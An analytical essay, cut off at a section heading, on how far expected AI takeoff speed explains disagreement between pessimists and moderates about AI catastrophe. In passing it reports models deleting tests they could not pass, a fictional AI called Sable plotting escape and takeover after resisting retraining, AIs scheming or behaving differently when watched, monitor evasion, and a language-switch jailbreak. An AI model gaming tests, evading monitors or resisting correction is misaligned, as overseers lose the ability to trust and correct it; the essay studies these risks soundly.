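# How far does takeoff speed explain disagreement about AI risk? The problem of correlated beliefs

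## The split between pessimists and moderates, and the claim that takeoff speed explains it

Some researchers think that AI systems far more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. The worry began among a small circle of bloggers and nonprofit researchers more than two decades ago, and people inside the leading AI companies now share it. Some call the disaster close to certain if anyone builds such a system with today's methods, while others, who know the same arguments and often work on the same problems, put the chance nearer one in ten. A common explanation for this disagreement is that they expect different takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. People may have many chances to correct mistakes if AI improves gradually, but they will have none if it improves suddenly.

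The explanation is plausible and hard to check, because people who differ about takeoff speed usually differ about a good deal else too.

Researchers use p(doom) as shorthand for their estimates of the probability of doom. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The estimates fall into three rough groups.

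Pessimists think that building superintelligent AI (AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) with anything like present methods would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Problem* (2025), by MIRI's research leadership, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls Yudkowsky telling the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

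A moderate takes the risk seriously but thinks catastrophe is far from certain and that available work can make it less likely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, counts as a moderate by his estimate of the risk, though less clearly by his tone. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In the same statement, which Marcus (2026) reprinted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

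Sceptics put the risk of AI catastrophe this century at around one percent or less. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of his own company, gave a figure below 0.01 percent in 2024. More recently, Scribner reports, he has said that any estimate would be a wild guess, but that catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, agrees that any estimate is a guess, but his own in August 2026 was 10 to 20 percent.

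The gap between two people or groups is the difference between their probabilities of catastrophe. MIRI's figure is about 80 points higher than Hubinger's, but they are estimates of different things. MIRI's is conditional on there being no aggressive policy response. Hubinger's has no such condition, covers ten years, and is only a lower bound. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 12 percent chance of arriving within the decade, and a 90 percent chance of causing extinction if it did, would report about 11 percent and still be a pessimist. Part of any gap may come from differences in the conditions and time periods of the estimates, which no theory of takeoff will explain.

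### What takeoff speed measures

Writers measure takeoff speed differently, so a "slow" takeoff means different things to different writers. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it by elapsed time. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, measured it by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be unprecedented.

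A slow takeoff could also be over quickly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human work and its output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced 1/81 of what people did. Over those four years the total rose from about 1.01 units to 2, just short of doubling, and a little growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though AI went from about one percent of human output to three times human output in five years.

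The researcher Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion with a model based on computing power. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives his central estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Only that last year is beyond human level and so counts as takeoff in the strict sense, yet people had been calling this sort of scenario slow.

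Hence the complaint in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that the word mixes up how smooth progress is with how soon it comes; the essay prefers "smooth" and "sharp". How soon powerful AI arrives is a separate matter, which the field calls timelines. The two can come apart: *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines the case for wanting AI that arrives early and then improves gradually. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

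The dispute starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one still, in an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky took this up in the 2000s. His blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares ordinary progress to the returns on a fixed investment in a bond, which add up along a straight line, y = m·t. An AI that improves itself is more like an investor who uses the returns to buy more bonds. Its growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, so it is exponential. Yudkowsky expected real AI to depart from this curve and either peter out or "go FOOM", his word for an explosive rise, because a pace that people could keep up with would need an unlikely balance of diminishing returns. One reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation does not distinguish fast growth from slow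 until somebody estimates m. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky at length in late 2008. He expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people adding inventions over decades. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a live rematch in June 2011 and the book that MIRI made of the exchange in 2013. That year MIRI also announced *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a 93-page report in which Yudkowsky tried to make Good's thesis more formal.

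Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and his version of the gradualist case lost support as machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading. Christiano restated the case in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that people can nearly always build a somewhat worse version of a thing first, and that a somewhat worse version of world-changing AI would already change the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay at length in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexamples, as the blog Astral Codex Ten retells them in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, were the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse forerunner, and the human brain. Neuron numbers roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees with little effect, then roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who went on to build spaceships.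 Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness all the time, so usefulness should rise more evenly. During the debate he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three by his own economic test, and at 10 to 20 percent for the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky has in mind. A later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently his, raises the first figure to between 40 and 50 percent.

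### Why a slower takeoff is supposed to be safer

Developers make today's AI behave by watching it fail and fixing what they see. MIRI argues that this method breaks down at superintelligence because many of the problems that matter there do not show up in weaker systems. Developers would have to solve those problems on what MIRI calls the "first critical try", with little chance to learn from a failure. The basic argument for a slow takeoff is that it gives developers many tries instead of one.

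If AI improves in small steps, engineers can always test a system only slightly weaker than the next one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that the smaller the change from an AI known to be safe to an untested successor, the less likely the successor is to be suddenly catastrophic. Kraus describes how researchers could also use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. This requires a period when AI is good enough to help with the research but too weak to seize power. That period might last years in a slow takeoff, but it would hardly exist in a takeoff that took days.

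Takeoff speed also affects how people outside the laboratory can respond. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as one in which the upheaval becomes obvious before it becomes deadly, and governments have time to act. In a fast takeoff, the conventional view is still that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, so safety methods have to be worked out beforehand, without transformative AI to test them on. A small project might also take off alone before anyone could stop it.

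A slow takeoff would still be dangerous, and some of its features add to the risk. Small risks add up, so ten steps that each carry a 3 percent chance of disaster carry about a 26 percent chance together. As upgrades pass without incident, people get used to them and those who still worry look more alarmist. A society that depends on AI will also not readily switch it off. A fast takeoff has one advantage, which is that whoever builds the first system controls the whole process, so a careful team could in principle get everything right without persuading a legislature. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* weighs many of these points and still favors a slow takeoff, though without much confidence.

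That verdict seems fair, but extra time helps only if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones and companies and governments act on what they learn. Someone who doubts both won't find a ten-year takeoff very reassuring. Two people can therefore accept the plain argument, agree on the speed, and still disagree widely about the danger.

### Cruxes, attributions and two doctors

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. Takeoff speed is a crux for a moderate who would become a pessimist on learning that the transition to superintelligence will take a week, but it need not be one for a pessimist. Yudkowsky denies that his case depends on a fast takeoff. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, Collier insists that it must.

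Attributing disagreement to a premise is a stronger claim than calling the premise a crux. It means claiming that a given share of the gap is due to that premise. For example, someone might claim that 50 of the 80 points between a pessimist and a moderate would disappear if the two agreed about takeoff but still disagreed about everything else. People are tempted to make such claims because low risk estimates and belief in gradual takeoff do seem to go together. Collier describes a field in which most concerned researchers doubt that AI capabilities will explode uncontrollably, and also think future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for safety work to be useful now. But this means a third belief, about how far lessons carry over from one system to the next, goes along with the other two, so the pattern alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to takeoff.

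Two doctors each start from even odds that a patient has a blood clot. A scan suggests a clot, but a blood test suggests none. The first doctor trusts only the scan, which multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The second trusts only the blood test, which divides the odds by nine, and arrives at 10 percent. They are now 80 points apart, and a colleague attributes the whole gap to the scan.

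Suppose the second doctor comes to trust the scan and still trusts the blood test. The two results cancel, the estimate rises to 50 percent, and the scan accounts for half the gap. But suppose the doctor's views on both tests came from one teacher, who distrusted the scan and trusted the blood test. Accepting the scan then means accepting that the teacher was a poor judge of tests, so the doctor stops trusting the blood test too. The estimate now rises to 90 percent, and the scan seems to account for the whole gap. The teacher is a common cause, an influence that produces both beliefs and so makes them correlated. How much of the disagreement the scan explains depends on whether the second belief is allowed to change along with the first. Neither the corridor remark nor the claim that "it all comes down to takeoff speed" specifies this.

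Most of the measured data on AI risk compare concerned people with sceptics, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with two groups of forecasters, but the dispute over takeoff is mainly among the concerned. A sceptic at 1 percent and a moderate at 10 percent differ by nine percentage points, while that moderate and a pessimist at 90 percent differ by eighty. A premise that accounts for four points would explain nearly half of the first gap but only a twentieth of the second.

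The two disputes can also be about different things. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who rejects the talk of extinction, grants that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day, but he objects that nobody has shown how they would kill every human, even if they wanted to. Learning whether takeoff will be fast or slow would do little to answer that objection. A study of people like Marcus could therefore find that takeoff speed hardly matters, even though it might still explain most of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hubinger.

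## Stating the premise and asking both sides what a slower takeoff would change

Before anyone can attribute part of a disagreement about AI risk to takeoff speed, they have to say exactly which belief about speed they mean, then ask people on both sides what they would conclude if they were wrong about it. In two long public arguments in 2025, people who had thought about AI risk for years spent much of their effort on these two steps, and speed turned out to be only part of what divided them.

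One argument followed Collier's September review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The other began a month earlier, in the comments under MIRI's essay *The Problem*.

### From an intelligence explosion to "more than one shot"

Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the premise on which their certainty depends, but Collier describes that premise in different ways. In the review's original wording, which Harms (2025) quotes at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the premise was an intelligence explosion, and Collier called it "load-bearing for everything that follows." In the current version, Collier instead names fast takeoff, defined as a rapid and sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability on most intellectual tasks, and a few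 sentences later describes the premise as "some radical discontinuity."

Expecting an intelligence explosion is different from expecting a fast takeoff or a discontinuity. An intelligence explosion is a mechanism, in which AI builds better AI. Fast takeoff refers to how long the rise takes. A discontinuity is a large step between one system and the next, and it could come after ten years of stagnation. Harms points out that the scenario *AI 2027* extrapolates fairly predictable trends and still arrives at an intelligence explosion, so smooth progress need not be slow. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to argue that smooth progress can also get out of control. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above it, and a reaction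 that would have petered out runs away instead.

Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, tested Collier's original claim by going through the book's argument step by step. The book argues that AI that surpasses people is possible and will come eventually. Its mind will be alien, and its makers won't understand it well enough to give it values they can rely on. Training it to be nice won't fix that. It will want power as a means to almost any goal. People will get only one chance to get its values right. Only the last of these steps has any obvious connection with speed. Yudkowsky and Soares had built the takeover story in the middle of their book around an AI that can't improve itself much until long after humanity has lost control, to show that their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

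Yudkowsky and Soares give the same answer in their own words in the online supplement. They think a very fast takeoff is decently likely, but their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, quickly or slowly. They think the possibility of a fast takeoff means the world has to act sooner, because there may be little time left once the danger is plain. Takeoff speed is therefore a crux for their view of when to act, but hardly one for their view of the outcome. If asked only whether speed "matters", they would say yes, which could easily be misread as a claim about the outcome.

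Clara Collier replied to Harms in the comments and agreed that it was inaccurate to say the book needs an intelligence explosion. Collier had tried several finer distinctions in drafts before choosing "the most extreme formulation". Collier still held that the book needs a radical discontinuity between the first human-level AI and the systems before it, and cited the takeover story as evidence. In that story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new technique, and it produces a workable plan to escape its makers and, within months, take over the world.

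A commenter who defended the book didn't think this was discontinuous at all. Earlier AIs in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining. Sable was the first that could act on those thoughts successfully, and any story of this kind has to reach that point eventually, however gradual it is. The engineers had combined three technical advances in one training run, and the commenter thought real generations of models had differed by about as much. At worst, in the commenter's view, the story was a somewhat unusual continuation of current trends.

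Collier asked why, if Sable really is just more of the same, the lessons engineers learned from its predecessors wouldn't help to contain it. The commenter had an example from the book that partly answers this. In late 2022 companies trained their chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Switching languages involves no leap in ability, so a safeguard can break without any discontinuity in what the AI can do. But users found this failure and everybody survived it, and one failure is little evidence of how often to expect them. Collier replied that supervision has often worked, too.

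By this point the premise had changed again. Collier suspected that the real crux was "whether gradualism implies having more than one shot." The rewording of the review supports this. Collier originally wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares must be assuming that existing AIs are so unlike "the thing on the other side of FOOM" that present work is irrelevant. The current text says that existing AIs must be so different from the superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything. The objection still works without FOOM, so it can't have been mainly about FOOM.

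Harms also thinks Collier conflated having only one attempt with having no relevant experience. Suppose astronomers spot an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Decades of experience with spacecraft would be relevant, but people would still get only one attempt, because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. On this view, today's alignment research is relevant but insufficient. Harms agrees that a slow takeoff would help by letting researchers learn from failures "on related goals that are likely easier", but it would not give them a second attempt at the goal itself.

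Christiano, who is on the other side of the debate, had made the same distinction in 2022. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects several reviewers' versions of Collier's objection, quotes Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often slides from saying that alignment must work on the first critical try to saying that developers can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. He and Harms therefore agree that alignment must work on the first critical try, but disagree about how much developers can learn from earlier experiments and failures.

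Collier thinks a slower takeoff would turn certain doom into a situation where "we might be fine". Without a discontinuity, Collier wrote, the case for doom is "maybe plausible" but not certain. Harms conceded that the book doesn't prove certainty, though he still thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if progress is fairly slow. That exchange is progress, but neither of them gave a number. Their positions are consistent with a slower takeoff lowering the probability of doom from 99 percent to 90, or to 51.

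### Three years with human-level AI

The thread under MIRI's essay started with the claim that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outperforms any human at it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, asked for a citation. One of the essay's defenders went through the record and mostly agreed with him. Chess programs were comparable to human players by the mid-1960s and took about forty years to become seriously superhuman. Go programs took about eight years, and programs that recognize dogs in photographs took perhaps five. The defender suggested a milder sentence, in which people usually can't compete within "a handful of years" of AI becoming competitive with professionals, and asked whether the essay's core point would still hold.

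Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought the milder premise changed a great deal. If AI spent a few years about as good as people at programming, machine learning research and other remote work, but not wildly better, superintelligence would arrive in a world quite unlike this one. Everyone would see that AI is a huge deal. Researchers could put the human-level systems to work on alignment, study them to learn when AI turns against its developers, and use them for jobs they wouldn't trust to anything smarter. These systems might themselves be dangerous, but people could probably control them. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent. When the defender asked whether a three-year window would change the takeaway, Shlegeris replied that after thinking it through he found takeover "3x less likely."

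Shlegeris didn't show his working or say exactly what he was comparing, so the figure is a considered guess. He probably means that takeover is three times as likely without the window as with it. The gap between the two cases depends on how likely he thinks the window is, which he also didn't say. If he thinks it 80 percent likely, his overall 35 percent splits into 25 percent with the window and 75 percent without it, since 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 35. If he gives the window even odds, the figures are 17.5 and 52.5 percent. In the 80 percent case, persuading him that there would be no window would raise his estimate from 35 to 75 percent, which would move him from a moderate position to a nearly pessimistic one.

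But he may have been comparing his estimate with MIRI's 90 percent or more, since 35 percent is a bit over a third of that. If so, he would be attributing nearly all of his disagreement with MIRI to the window, which is a much bolder claim. He would also be comparing takeover with extinction, which are different outcomes. The two readings are easy to confuse, but a premise can have a large effect on one person's estimate without explaining why someone else's is higher.

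On the other side, someone who had helped edit the essay doubted that anybody could predict much about those three years. The editor thought people who planned to make the most of the window were relying on a few hopeful stories, such as a breakthrough in interpreting AI systems' internals or weakly superhuman AI solving alignment. The editor granted that each might work, but argued that whatever made one fail would probably make the others fail too, so even together they shouldn't inspire much confidence. The editor also questioned whether a gradual takeoff would be safer, saying "it's not clear to me that it is in fact better."

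Shlegeris objected to the essay even on those terms. He argued that someone who expects an enemy to invade the United States, but has no idea on which coast, shouldn't go around describing an invasion of the East Coast, even if they would want a bigger army either way. In the same way, writers who think that speed doesn't affect the conclusion shouldn't tell a story that assumes a fast takeoff, because readers can't then check whether the conclusion holds in a slow one. The editor was about 70 percent confident that most of the essay's points did hold in a slow takeoff. Shlegeris named MIRI's claim about the first critical try as one that he thought didn't.

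### The dragon

Yudkowsky then joined in to defend that claim with an analogy about raising a dragon in a city. A baby dragon is safe to experiment on, but a grown one can defeat the army and burn the city down. However much the keepers learn from the baby, their methods have to work on the adult the first time, because a mistake then is fatal. "What if the dragon matures in a decade instead of a day?" he asked, and answered that the keepers would still face the same problem. They would also face it if there were a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, all growing at slightly different rates.

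The argument depends on generalization, meaning how well something that holds in one set of conditions carries over to another. Developers can observe and correct failures only in AIs too weak to take over, but their methods need to work on AIs strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky argues that time doesn't remove the difference between those conditions. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, complained in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that the book's reasoning depends on a single threshold beyond which it is too late to recover, and that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest such a threshold. A reply posted under Barak's piece states the dragon argument in one sentence: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

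This is correct as far as it goes, and Shlegeris said so. No plan for crossing from safe conditions to dangerous ones avoids all risk. But Yudkowsky has to show that the crossing would *probably* fail, and a difference between the two situations doesn't establish that. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The dangerous conditions might be like the safe ones in every way that matters. To show otherwise, someone has to explain why an AI's ability to take over would make a tested method stop working.

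Shlegeris suggested comparing the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to get rid of people with the level at which they become able to. The bad case is the one where AIs reach both at about the same time, but he saw no strong reason why the two levels should be close together. If the wish comes much later than the ability, developers for a while have AIs that are far more capable than they are and aren't plotting against them, and can ask those AIs for help. If the wish comes much earlier, developers can study plotting and test remedies in systems too weak to succeed. He added that individual people are clever enough to plot but generally not clever enough to overpower humanity.

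Takeoff speed matters to a moderate's argument because it determines how much time passes between two capability thresholds. Thresholds that are far apart in capability may be crossed three years apart if progress is slow, but only a weekend apart if it is fast, which is too short to be useful. A slower takeoff makes no difference, however, if both thresholds sit at the same level of ability, or if nothing learned before the second threshold still applies after it.

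The best explanation in either exchange for why a method might stop working at that point is that the AI would know whether it was being tested. MIRI compares the problem to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. Another commenter in the thread imagined a satellite with one set of software for testing and another for launch, whose engineers may test only the first. Unlike most products, an AI waiting for its chance would behave differently depending on whether a failure would count, and the commenter doubted that anyone could build a fake opportunity convincing enough to fool it.

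Shlegeris largely agreed, too, that if AIs are working against their developers, good behaviour before they can win is poor evidence of how they will behave afterwards. But he drew a different conclusion from this, that developers should try to make sure AIs aren't adversaries by the time they could win, and that weaker systems are good places to experiment with ways of doing so. The argument had now narrowed to whether anyone can detect and fix adversarial aims in AIs weaker than the ones that could win, and neither of them had said how many years it would take.

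### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky made one more argument, in which he granted gradual progress and many separate AIs. Suppose that two dozen things change between the conditions where failure can be seen and the conditions where it kills. Twelve of them give some earlier sign, which an alert developer notices. The developer imagines six more in advance and looks for them. The other six are surprises. Two thirds of the clever solutions that worked in testing survive these surprises and a third don't, which Yudkowsky concluded would be fatal.

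The numbers are an illustration, and the argument depends mostly on its structure. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between an invented pessimist and an invented optimist, objects that anybody can make an outcome look unlikely by cutting it into enough pieces. If each of 24 independent steps has a 95 percent chance of going right, the chance that they all do is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. Reaching 90 percent would require 99.6 percent for each step, which feels absurdly confident. Image generators work, and the steps in learning to draw weren't independent. A sceptic who treated hands, birds and pleasing colours as separate things to learn could have argued in the same way that a program would surely fail at one of them.

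It also matters whether all the solutions must work or only one. A commenter under MIRI's essay pointed out that if a developer has several monitors and can shut the AI down when any one of them raises an alarm, two thirds of them working is plenty. If five safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of surviving, the chance that all five hold is about 13 percent, while the chance that at least one does is 99.6 percent. Yudkowsky's conclusion assumes something like the case where all must hold. But the 99.6 percent figure has the same weakness as his own calculation, because it treats the failures as independent. An AI that has learned to think in a way one monitor can't read may well have evaded the other four too.

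So the arithmetic doesn't settle the disagreement, which depends on whether two dozen things change at all. Shlegeris said that machine learning doesn't normally produce so many massive discontinuities. Yudkowsky asked whether he really expected AIs to improve themselves, overtake individual people, overtake humanity and become able to seize the world at comfortable intervals, with only one thing breaking at a time. In a slow takeoff, those changes are more likely to come one at a time, so that people can deal with each before the next. A fast takeoff therefore makes the two-dozen argument much stronger, while the dragon argument holds at any speed.

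Both sides also appealed to experience. Yudkowsky told Shlegeris that existing techniques were already failing, since Anthropic's Sonnet models had started deleting tests that their code couldn't pass. Shlegeris answered that this was a poor example of a surprise, because people including Yudkowsky had predicted for years that AIs would learn to game their tests. As far as he could tell, the behaviour had since become rarer as methods improved, even though the models had grown more capable. He said he would change his mind, and start to expect strangeness at every later step, if something really strange turned up with every tenfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) and nobody could find it in weaker models even after knowing what to look for.

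That is a real test, and the researchers who study odd behaviour in language models could run it. But Yudkowsky didn't think it was the right one. He said that what mattered was what people actually failed to anticipate, not what they could have discovered in weaker systems if they had looked. A comment under the dialogue adds that a team that notices and fixes one problem after another has shown it can repair problems, but not that it can foresee them. Its record suggests that it won't foresee the next one either. So a moderate who cites a string of successful repairs hasn't shown that people have the foresight a first critical try requires.

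Shlegeris had been arguing about what careful people could do with gradual progress, and he expected real companies to be far more reckless than that. So part of the apparent disagreement about whether lessons carry over was actually about whether anyone would bother to learn them.

### Asking the question twice

Shlegeris thinks two or three extra years with human-level AI would cut the chance of catastrophe to about a third. Yudkowsky considered whether Anthropic would get two extra years to test its ideas before lives depended on them, and wrote, "I think they could not do it either way." He gave no probability, but the extra time can't have changed his estimate much.

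They also disagree about speed. If both expected a takeoff lasting several years, Yudkowsky's view of the risk would stay roughly the same, but if both expected one lasting a week, Shlegeris would move much closer to Yudkowsky's view. How much of their disagreement about risk speed explains therefore depends on whose estimate of speed one imagines changing. The same problem arises when dividing the disagreement among several premises. A survey covering only how fast they expect takeoff to be would miss their disagreement about what follows from its speed.

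That further difference is mostly about generalization. Yudkowsky expects methods that worked on safe systems to fail on dangerous ones, so he thinks more time with safe systems would help little. Shlegeris thinks the methods have a fair chance of working, and more time would let people develop them. Greenblatt's estimates in the thread under MIRI's essay illustrate how these questions combine. He gives about a 60 percent chance that AIs won't scheme (secretly work against their developers) until some way past the point where they outdo top human experts at nearly everything. He gives about a 35 percent chance that this happens and that people also have enough time at that level to hand alignment research over to AIs that do it properly. This implies roughly a 58 percent chance of the second given the first. The 35 percent is the chance of a *good* outcome and is unrelated to Shlegeris's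 figure. The second estimate depends directly on takeoff speed, as well as on the quality of the AIs' work. The first is a guess about what training does to an AI, and someone who put it at 5 percent would get a 3 percent chance of this good outcome even if takeoff were slow.

Some moderates deny that there will be a critical try to prepare for, so the disagreement isn't only about generalization. In the comments on Harms's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that without an explosion no single system ever takes over. He compared the transition to genetic engineering that makes each generation of people a little more capable than the last. The enhanced people would gradually fill the important jobs, and no one would ever have built "the superhuman" that had to be right the first time. Collier doubts that intelligence alone is enough to conquer the world. An AI planning to use engineered organisms,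 for instance, might need years of slow experiments first. If so, AIs could exceed human experts for a long time without being able to take over, and what happened in the meantime would depend on how people responded. Harms guessed that this was where he and Collier differed most.

Another commenter replied to Barnett by defining a try as critical if the AI is powerful enough that people would lose control of the world if its alignment failed. This definition doesn't mention speed, a single AI, or even superintelligence. A moderate can answer, as Barnett does, that no such try will ever come because institutions and other AIs will always be able to contain a failure, or, as Shlegeris does, that one will come but people will be much better prepared by then. Slow progress makes either answer easier to believe, but Barnett's depends on institutions keeping up, and Shlegeris's depends on earlier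 lessons carrying over to the critical try. A pessimist can grant Shlegeris all the time he assumes and still say that those lessons won't carry over.

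## Tracing why takeoff beliefs come with other beliefs

People who expect a fast takeoff also tend to think that an AI's good behaviour will break down as its abilities grow, that a capable AI will be an agent with goals of its own, that AI won't help much with alignment research before it is dangerous, and that governments will react too late. People who expect a slow takeoff tend to be more hopeful on all four points. In the example of the two doctors, the share of the gap due to the scan depended on why the doctor's two opinions went together. We face the same difficulty in working out how much of the disagreement about AI risk is due to takeoff speed, so we have to start with the reasons for connecting each of these beliefs to speed. Most of these reasons are good, but a person can reject any one of the connections without contradicting themselves.

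### Four beliefs that go with speed

The idea that intelligence has a core connects generalization to speed. If one or two insights are enough to make an AI good at nearly everything, its abilities will all jump at once and takeoff will be fast, but its values may not improve with them. One respondent to *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, an online request for readers' cruxes, explained why Soares and Yudkowsky expect this. If an AI has wrong ideas about physics, its plans will fail and those failures will correct it, but nothing corrects wrong ideas about what people value. The respondent thought this worry was soundest if AI improves mainly through better network designs, which would have to generalize a long way from a fixed body of training data in one step that nobody can inspect. If developers instead have models write new training data that goes slightly beyond the old, people can read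 it and step in when it starts to go wrong.

Christiano makes a related point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that developers keep training their systems as ability rises, so no method has to make good behaviour generalize from a very weak system to a very strong one in a single step. This argument holds only if ability rises gradually, so his optimism about generalization depends on his view of takeoff.

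But someone could expect an AI's ability to jump and its good behaviour to survive. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah describe one way this might happen in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). They call an AI "corrigible" if it tries to help its overseer, keeps improving its understanding of what the overseer wants, and makes sure that any system it builds does the same. Small errors in its aims would tend to shrink, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a basin. If the basin is broad, an AI that started inside it could become vastly more capable in a week and still be on people's side. Cottier and Shah note that people who hope to find such an AI by experiment are counting on plenty of trial and error, and therefore on no sudden jump, but they could do the experiments before the jump. Someone could also expect slow progress and still expect alignment to fail, as in Yudkowsky's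 dragon example, where the keepers' methods fail however slowly the animal grows.

Speed and agency are linked partly by definition, because Cottier and Shah define a discontinuity as explosive growth up to, or after, the first "agentive" AGI, meaning one that behaves like a single agent pursuing goals. They are also linked in substance, because a single agent that can do AI research can apply each improvement to itself. The main alternative in their diagram is a world of AI services, where many specialized systems each do a job and people automate AI research one piece at a time, so no single system is in a position to improve explosively.

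The total capability of the services taken together could explode, however, even if no individual system got any smarter on a given amount of hardware. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risk) project, which built a larger map of the same debate, describes a loop in which AI systems design better hardware, the hardware runs more AI systems, and those design still better hardware. The loop doesn't require any system to have goals beyond its task. Agents could also appear in a slow takeoff. Another respondent to the request for cruxes was 95 percent confident that people can easily turn language models into agents and that this will get easier. On that view, agents will exist at any takeoff speed because users want them.

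Christiano's list is the best source on AI-assisted research. He expects AI to improve AI by doing research, as people do, and to get better at it gradually. He thinks AI systems will help in small ways, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to be able to greatly speed up alignment research too. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI to improve itself extremely fast before it makes superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. The two therefore disagree about the order of events as well as the speed. Christiano grants that AI assistance doesn't make the problem go away, but says it undermines the argument that self-improvement soon makes AI lethal, because alignment work speeds up as well.

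A pessimist can accept that AI research and alignment research speed up together and draw the opposite conclusion. Takeoff begins at about the time AI overtakes people at AI research. If alignment research is similar work, AI will overtake people at both at about the same time, and by then takeoff will be under way. The obvious reply is that AI can be useful before it overtakes people. Systems that did half the work in each field would already help, and a leading company could assign more of them to alignment.

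Someone could also expect a sudden takeoff and still count on AI's help with alignment, if the systems before the jump are good enough at research. Or they could expect a slow takeoff and no help, if nobody can tell good alignment research from bad. Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field, while pessimists say that people have often admired alignment ideas that turned out to be wrong. That disagreement has nothing to do with speed. Christiano's list had also claimed that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of the world. He withdrew that claim after a reader called it a high bar, though he still thinks AI's contribution may be large compared with people's.

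The plainest reason to connect institutions with takeoff speed is that they need time to notice a danger and agree on a response. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, another part of the MTAIR work, adds that faster growth tends to widen the leading project's lead, which makes it harder for the rest of the world to restrain that project.

Christiano is again an exception, because he expects a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky does but has almost as low an opinion of institutions. He wrote in his 2022 list that the world might well do nothing useful even if everyone agreed about the danger. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. Companies can also build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it. He says this makes the institutional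 problem "vastly harder" but has less effect on the scientific one. Even with his slower takeoff, he expects the change from AI with a large impact to an unrecognizable world to take years rather than decades, and he sees a real chance that it takes months.

### Speed and difficulty as separate axes

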